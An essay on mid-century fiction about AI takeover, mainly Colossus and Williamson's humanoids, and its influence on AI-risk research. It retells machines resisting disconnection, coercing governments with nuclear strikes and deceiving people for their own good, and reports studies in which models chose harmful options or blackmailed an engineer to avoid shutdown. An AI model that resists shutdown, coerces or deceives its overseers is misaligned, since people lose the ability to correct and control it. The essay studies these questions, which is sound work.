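D. F. Jones was a naval commander in the Second World War, according to his publisher, Hachette Australia. In *Colossus*, his first novel, the President of the United States of North America hands control of the country's nuclear weapons to a computer under the Rocky Mountains. The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts, but the President is glad to be rid of the responsibility. He announces that "no human being can touch Colossus", a line quoted in Kirkus Reviews' 1967 notice. He means this to be reassuring, because a machine without emotions will not panic or start a war in anger, and nobody can sabotage it.

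Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* accepts most of the film's plot but doubts that engineers would leave themselves no way to unplug the machine. The President does have a reason, since an off switch on a nuclear deterrent would give an enemy a way to disarm the country. It is harder to excuse him for making the handover permanent on the first day, before anyone knows how Colossus will behave, a mistake Sledge also made.

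Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. The request worries Forbin because he did not design Colossus to be able to ask for things. Both governments agree to the link. The machines begin with simple multiplication and quickly move on to mathematics that no human can follow. The leaders disconnect the machines because they fear for their military secrets.

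The computers demand that the leaders restore the connection, and when they refuse, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders give in. From then on, Colossus and Guardian can enforce any order with the weapons the two governments built to protect themselves. They have Guardian's chief designer killed and put Forbin under constant surveillance. He pretends to have an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, so that they can talk in private, and through her he helps organise a secret attempt to disarm the missiles. Colossus notices the attempt, waits, and then responds by causing a nuclear explosion.

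It then offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead". It promises to end famine and disease as well as war, and tells Forbin that people will eventually love it.

### The film and the later novels

Joseph Sargent's film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, keeps this plot and changes some of the details:

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
|---|---|---|
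| First missiles | The computers destroy both in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands | Colossus stops the Soviet missile; the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a town |
| Punishment for sabotage | One warhead explodes in its silo and a missile hits Los Angeles | Two warheads explode, one in each country |
| Site of the next computer | The Isle of Wight | Crete, whose 500,000 people must leave |
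| Forbin's reply to the prediction of love | "Never!", followed by a doubtful "Never?" | "Never!" |

The last change matters most. Jones hints that Colossus may be right about Forbin, while the film leaves him defiant.

The film also shows the handover as a physical act. Forbin walks alone through the enormous machine, switching it on, and then seals it behind a barrier of radiation. *Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California website, notes how small the camera makes him look and criticizes the way the scientists escape blame for what they built. They do escape it in the plot, though Forbin blames himself for the deaths.

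Early reviewers liked the novel. Kirkus Reviews called its impact "stunning", and a reviewer for the British magazine *SF Impulse* thought the theme familiar but the book compulsively readable. The film cost about $2 million and did badly at the box office. Universal opened it in New York in 1970 as *The Forbin Project*, withdrew it, and released it again under the longer title. The cinemas that *Variety* tracked took only about $309,000. But Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* gave it a good review, and it received a Hugo nomination.

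Jones reversed the outcome in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). Five years on, Colossus has abolished war and poverty, but it also beheads its opponents and runs cruel experiments on people to understand emotion. A sect worships it, and Forbin has accepted its rule. He changes his mind when it sends Cleo, now his wife, to one of the experiments. Anonymous radio messages from Mars offer him a mathematical problem, which destroys Colossus.

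Freedom lasts a few minutes. Forbin's fellow conspirator Blake immediately uses Colossus's automated warships to threaten the world's capitals, hoping to rule in its place. Then Forbin learns that something is coming from Mars, and that Colossus had been preparing a defence. People can switch Colossus off, but only with help from outsiders who wanted its protection removed. By the end of the trilogy, according to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned to guard themselves. Jones had evidently become less sure that Forbin's "Never!" was the right answer.

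### Does either machine malfunction?

Sledge finds no fault in the Central. Even when describing how it threw him out, he says, "Its logic, as usual, was perfect." The Prime Directive tells the humanoids to obey people as well as guard them, but it doesn't say which duty comes first when somebody wants to do something risky, so refusing a risky order doesn't clearly break it. The humanoids do obey safe orders. When Sledge is lying on the floor, one of them refuses to fetch a doctor for him but agrees as soon as Underhill asks for the doctor on his own behalf. The humanoids work as designed, but this is still a failure of AI alignment, because they pursue what Sledge wrote down and he had wanted something else.

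Colossus is a more doubtful case. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer as developing "ambitions of its own". It does things that Forbin never planned, such as asking for the link and ordering a larger successor, and it kills thousands of the people it was supposed to defend. But a Strange Horizons review of the film presents its rule as an extension of the original task, since a machine that must guarantee peace has to control the species that makes war. Colossus gives the same account of itself in a broadcast quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained."

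The second reading explains more, because a computer with no goal except preventing war would still have reason to join forces with its rival, to stop anyone from disconnecting it and to become more capable. It also uses an existing method, nuclear deterrence, which keeps the peace by threatening to kill millions of people. The two governments built their computers to make that threat believable, and Colossus continues the policy but threatens its owners too. Things go wrong because Colossus is far more capable than Forbin expected, and because nobody told it to stay under human command while it kept the peace.

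The two kinds of rule would feel very different. The humanoids threaten nobody with death, but they regulate every part of life and will operate on people who remain unhappy, so Underhill has to pretend to be happy in his own car. Colossus kills freely but cares much less about what people feel. In the film, Forbin can tell it directly that he will never love it, and he negotiates how many nights a week he may spend with Cleo unobserved.

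### The case for their rule

There is a serious argument for accepting these machines. Sledge's people had just destroyed their planet, and the humanoids ended war, crime and poverty wherever they went. They also saved Sledge's life when he was dying of heart disease. Colossus takes over a world in which two governments could kill most of humanity by mistake. If a nuclear war was likely, the thousands of deaths Colossus causes might be the lesser harm. Sci-fi Interfaces concludes that Colossus is obviously not a good AI, but that its rule might be necessary if things were bad enough.

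The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction sums up the film's reply as "better to be human and idiotic", even at the risk of a third world war. This states a preference without giving a reason. Forbin can choose the risk for himself, but a nuclear war would also kill people who would rather have lived under Colossus. A better reply is that nobody can correct Colossus. If its idea of peace is wrong or cruel, as the experiments in the 1974 novel suggest, people can only obey or die.

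Williamson gives a fuller answer, though one part is less convincing now. Sledge thinks people lose heart because the humanoids are better than they are at everything, including chess. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and people still enjoy the game, so Gay might have gone back to her violin. The bans are a stronger objection, because they take away activities that people still want, and the surgery is an even stronger one. A humanoid assures Underhill that they have learned "how to make all men happy", but they do this partly by operating on anyone who disagrees, so their patients' happiness can't count as evidence that the service is good.

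Williamson saw some value in safety, but he objected to protection that nobody can refuse or outgrow. He told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control, and he expected people to keep their technology, including its dangerous parts.

Levin's UniComp offers similar benefits, but it has a human master and no comparable defences of its own. Chip can destroy it with explosives, but nobody could get explosives anywhere near the Central, and using them against Colossus would provoke a massacre. Responsibility is also easier to assign in Levin's novel, because Wei could have reprogrammed Uni at any time and chose not to, whereas Sledge wanted to give people back their freedom and his machine stopped him.

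## How far did these stories shape later pictures of AI risk?

Colossus resists disconnection and orders a larger successor, and AI researchers now worry that real systems might do similar things. The likeness alone doesn't show that anyone learned the worry from Jones, because two people can work out the same danger separately. Showing influence requires other evidence, such as a researcher citing the story or a film-maker acknowledging a debt to it. By that standard, the seven works have contributed very unequally to the stock scenes and figures through which people picture danger from AI.

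### Researchers who cite the stories

Of these stories, Forster's "The Machine Stops" has the strongest case for having shaped later pictures of AI risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, was discussing it in public by 2016. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he used the story to explain enfeeblement and called it "a pretty good exploration of this". He joked that Forster had invented the online lecture course in 1909, then ranked a future in which people have lost their purpose alongside nuclear war and the ruin of the biosphere.

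Russell also gives a reason to expect enfeeblement. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because society would otherwise collapse. Grades, honours and Nobel prizes encourage this learning, but he thinks they exist mostly because society has needed the skills. If machines remove that need, people may quickly lose the habit of learning. He slightly overstates his example when he says that nobody in Forster's story has a useful job, since Forster mentions workers who still know their own duties.

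As a remedy, Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. In the long run people do not want to become helpless, so Russell thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces, as a parent does. Williamson's humanoids do the opposite, but Russell does not mention them. He also does not mention Huxley or Levin when he objects to keeping a person content in servitude with "happy drugs". The reading list that 80,000 Hours published with the interview includes Forster, Iain M. Banks and Kazuo Ishiguro, but none of the other six works.

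Forster certainly gave Russell an illustration, but it is less clear whether he gave him the idea, because the argument about education would stand without him. Others take a different concern from the story. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy carries a warning that we are "well on our way" to Forster's dystopia, next to a passage by the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey about AI isolating people from one another. That concern is closer to Vashti's dislike of meeting people than to her physical weakness.

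Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) discuss both Colossus and Williamson's humanoids in a more technical paper, *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, which sorts real and imaginary failures by their consequences, the human intent behind them, how preventable they were and the stage at which the mistake entered. They summarise the film of *Colossus* as a story in which the AI "imprisons humanity to end conflict", and they attribute the same goal to the humanoids. That goal fits the humanoids only loosely, because they also guard people against minor injuries, even confiscating sewing needles.

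They code the film more precisely, placing the error in the system's operation and at the concept stage, which concerns whether anyone should have built it at all. They do not blame design, programming or testing, which supports the view that Colossus does roughly what its makers asked for.

But Scott and Yampolskiy present both works as variations on a theme that the *Terminator* films epitomize. The first of those films came out fourteen years after *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and thirty-seven years after "With Folded Hands". The passage therefore shows that two AI-safety researchers knew the older works in 2019, and that a later film had become the standard example.

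None of the seven appears in the short history that opens Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. Critch and Russell credit fiction with recognising the danger first. They name Samuel Butler, for his piece of 1863, and Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and ends with robots destroying humanity. Then they turn to scientists, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. They give only examples, so leaving a writer out is not a judgement on him, but they omit Forster even though Russell recommends him.

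### Wiener's warning and Williamson's story

Wiener has a place in that history because of a warning he gave in 1960. Critch and Russell summarise the risk he described as the difficulty of ensuring that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people actually prefer. This problem is now known as AI alignment, and Sledge's mistake is an almost exact example of it.

Williamson published his story thirteen years before Wiener's warning, but nothing in the record examined here connects the two. Both men were writing after the atomic bomb, and both could draw on much older material. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours introduces Russell's ideas with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter, and with stories of genies who grant careless wishes. Anyone who knew those tales and thought about automatic machinery could have come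 to the same worry.

Williamson still deserves credit for working the problem out early and in detail, whether or not Wiener ever read *Astounding*.

### Skynet, WarGames and the red pill

Viewers often see *Colossus* as an influence on two films of the 1980s. In *WarGames* (1983), the American military gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because human officers may hesitate to fire them. A teenager breaks into the system, thinks he has found a game, and nearly sets off a real war. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet turns against the people who built it.

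The premise is clearly shared, since Jones's President also hands over the missiles because he believes a machine will be more dependable than a person. But Colossus uses the threat of nuclear war to govern humanity, whereas the computer in *WarGames* stops once it learns that nobody can win such a war, and Skynet tries to destroy humanity. Without a statement from the film-makers naming Jones's novel or Sargent's film, both links count as resemblances. Nuclear deterrence and military computers were in the news throughout the period, so a screenwriter could have combined them without drawing on a novel from 1966.

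These characters also get mixed up in memory. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model (a system trained to predict text) recall scenes from science fiction. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches the missiles to preserve life on the planet. They note the error. In the film, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. The motive the model invented is much closer to the one Colossus gives.

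The claim for Levin's influence is bolder and has less evidence to support it. According to *This Perfect Day (Book)*, the page on his official website, the novel's influence can be found "far and wide", and above all in *The Matrix* (1999), where machines keep people in a simulated world. The page also suggests that the film's red pill, which wakes the hero to reality, may come from a red capsule that Chip receives. The 2003 sequel has a further likeness that the page does not mention, since its machines turn out to have planned for the rebels, much as Wei plans for his.

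An author's official site benefits from claims of influence, and this one quotes neither of the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed the film. Its claim about the capsule is also hedged with "may have". A drug that restores clear sight is a natural device in any story about a deceived population, particularly one that the authorities already drug. The link to *The Matrix* is therefore also a resemblance, and the two stories differ on the most important point, since machines control the false world of *The Matrix* while a man controls Uni.

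### Counting the decisions of fictional machines

Sermanet and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, also tried to measure how badly fictional machines behave. Their main finding is that the decisions of AIs and robots in science fiction match human judgements only 21.2% of the time. They listed 824 films, television programmes, novels and science books, but the percentage does not necessarily describe all of them.

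A language model produced the list of works, described their key moments without consulting the works themselves, and turned those moments into 9,056 questions, each with several possible answers. Three people then labelled the answers to just 51 of the questions, which came from six works: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The last is non-fiction and was included for its thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The main figures use only the 189 answers on which all three labellers agreed. A low score was likely because this small sample included both the paperclip AI and Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*.

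None of the seven works is in the labelled test. The longer list of written fiction includes "The Machine Stops" and *Player Piano* but omits *Brave New World*, "With Folded Hands", Jones's *Colossus* and *This Perfect Day*. That list mostly records what one model generated when prompted, and it includes Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, a fantasy with no robots in it, so it is not a reliable measure of which books people remember.

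A modern model did far better than the fictional machines. Its choices matched people's 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% with the best set of written rules. In this test, by Sermanet and colleagues, the model judged whether an action was desirable. A model can recognise a bad action in a test and still take it while pursuing a goal, so the researchers go too far in treating the results as evidence that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misread its instructions as disastrously as the paperclip machine.

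### Fiction as training data

Until recently, a story could affect AI only through the people who read it. Stories can now affect AI more directly, because the text that language models learn from includes stories about AI. A model told to act as an AI assistant might then behave the way it has learned that AIs behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, and changing only the text about AI. One version read ordinary web text. For another they filtered out most discussion of AI. For the remaining two they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either badly or well. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful option. In one scenario, the model is designing its own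 successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The added documents covered the situations in some of the scenarios but not in the rest, which served as a check. The figures show how often each version chose the harmful option:

| Text about AI in training | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
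| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in scenarios that the documents had not covered. The effect of the bad examples was small and did not extend to those scenarios. Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same training to follow instructions and behave safely. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the harmful option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. Oddly, the version with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. When they added the bad examples only near the end of the original training, however, the harmful effect lasted, and the model chose the harmful option about 42% of the time.

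This is good evidence that writing about AI affects how a model behaves, at least in small models answering two-option questions, but it is much weaker evidence about fiction. The filter removed news, technical articles and essays on AI safety as well as stories, so the drop from 45% to 31% cannot be attributed to the loss of science fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried adding friendly stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give Huck a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from Huck's story to a decision about its own shutdown.

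In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic blame fiction more directly. In earlier tests, Anthropic's Claude models and competing models had sometimes blackmailed an imaginary engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think Claude's safety training had not prepared it for such situations, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI to do. They say it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In support, they report that a model misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

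Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce blackmail with more fiction. They had a model write stories about AIs that follow the principles Anthropic has set out for Claude, using instructions that didn't mention blackmail. Training on these stories together with documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories matter. The stories may have succeeded where the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* did poorly because they narrate a character's reasons as well as its actions.

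Good stories could improve a model whatever had made it misbehave, so their success does not prove that science fiction was to blame. A set of conversations in which Claude gave users ethical advice also worked very well. To test whether science fiction was the cause, somebody would have to remove only the fiction from the training data and train the model again. A model might also work out, without having read about Colossus, that almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. One blackmailing model reasoned that its task was to serve American interests and that being shut down would end its ability to do so.

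Neither study singles out any of the seven works. Tice and colleagues include 32 fictional agents in their list of terms to filter, and give as examples HAL 9000 from *2001*, Skynet, and GLaDOS from the *Portal* video games. If the seven works do affect models, some probably matter more than others, though this is a guess from their plots that nobody has tested. Forster's Machine and Levin's Uni have little character for a model to imitate. Colossus has a voice and a mission, and it threatens people who try to disconnect it. The humanoids may be more troubling, since they are polite, helpful assistants who lie to people for their own good.

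### Does the imagery mislead?

Critics of AI-risk imagery object that it teaches people to fear the wrong thing, a machine that hates them or an army of robots. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) explains that Russell worries instead about a powerful AI that people can't control because they developed it poorly and did not test it enough, and he compares this to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Sermanet and colleagues add that writers have to make their stories exciting, which may draw attention away from the mundane problems that real robots cause.

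The objection has some force against *The Terminator*, but it hardly applies to the seven works, because no machine in them acts from hatred. Huxley's world has no ruling machine, and Forster's and Vonnegut's machines bear no ill will. The humanoids come closest to a robot army, but they take over Two Rivers through free trials and bank deposits. The objection fits Colossus best, because a viewer could easily remember its threats and forget that it was keeping the peace as instructed. The cruelty in Levin's novel comes from Wei rather than the computer.

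Even science fiction in general may be less concerned with evil machines than critics suppose. When Sermanet and colleagues had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works, the most common were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%) and cold calculation of the greater good (14.6%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%, and malice was not among the ten reasons they list. The labels share the weaknesses of the rest of the study, but they suggest that the genre usually depicts a danger close to the one Wiener worried about.

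All of the seven works except Huxley's may also mislead by giving the danger a single centre, such as a Machine, a brain on Wing IV or a computer under a mountain. Critch and Russell argue that looking for one rogue system is not enough. In a story they offer, competing companies automate their management, then most other jobs, because any firm that keeps its human workers falls behind. Eventually the companies trade mainly with one another, and even their boards can't tell whether they are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.

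This story has no single computer, like Colossus or Uni, that people could defy or blow up. Of the seven, it most resembles "The Machine Stops", in which people also lose control gradually, through a dependence that nobody planned. Russell knew Forster's story well by then, so he may have had it in mind, but he and Critch do not cite it.
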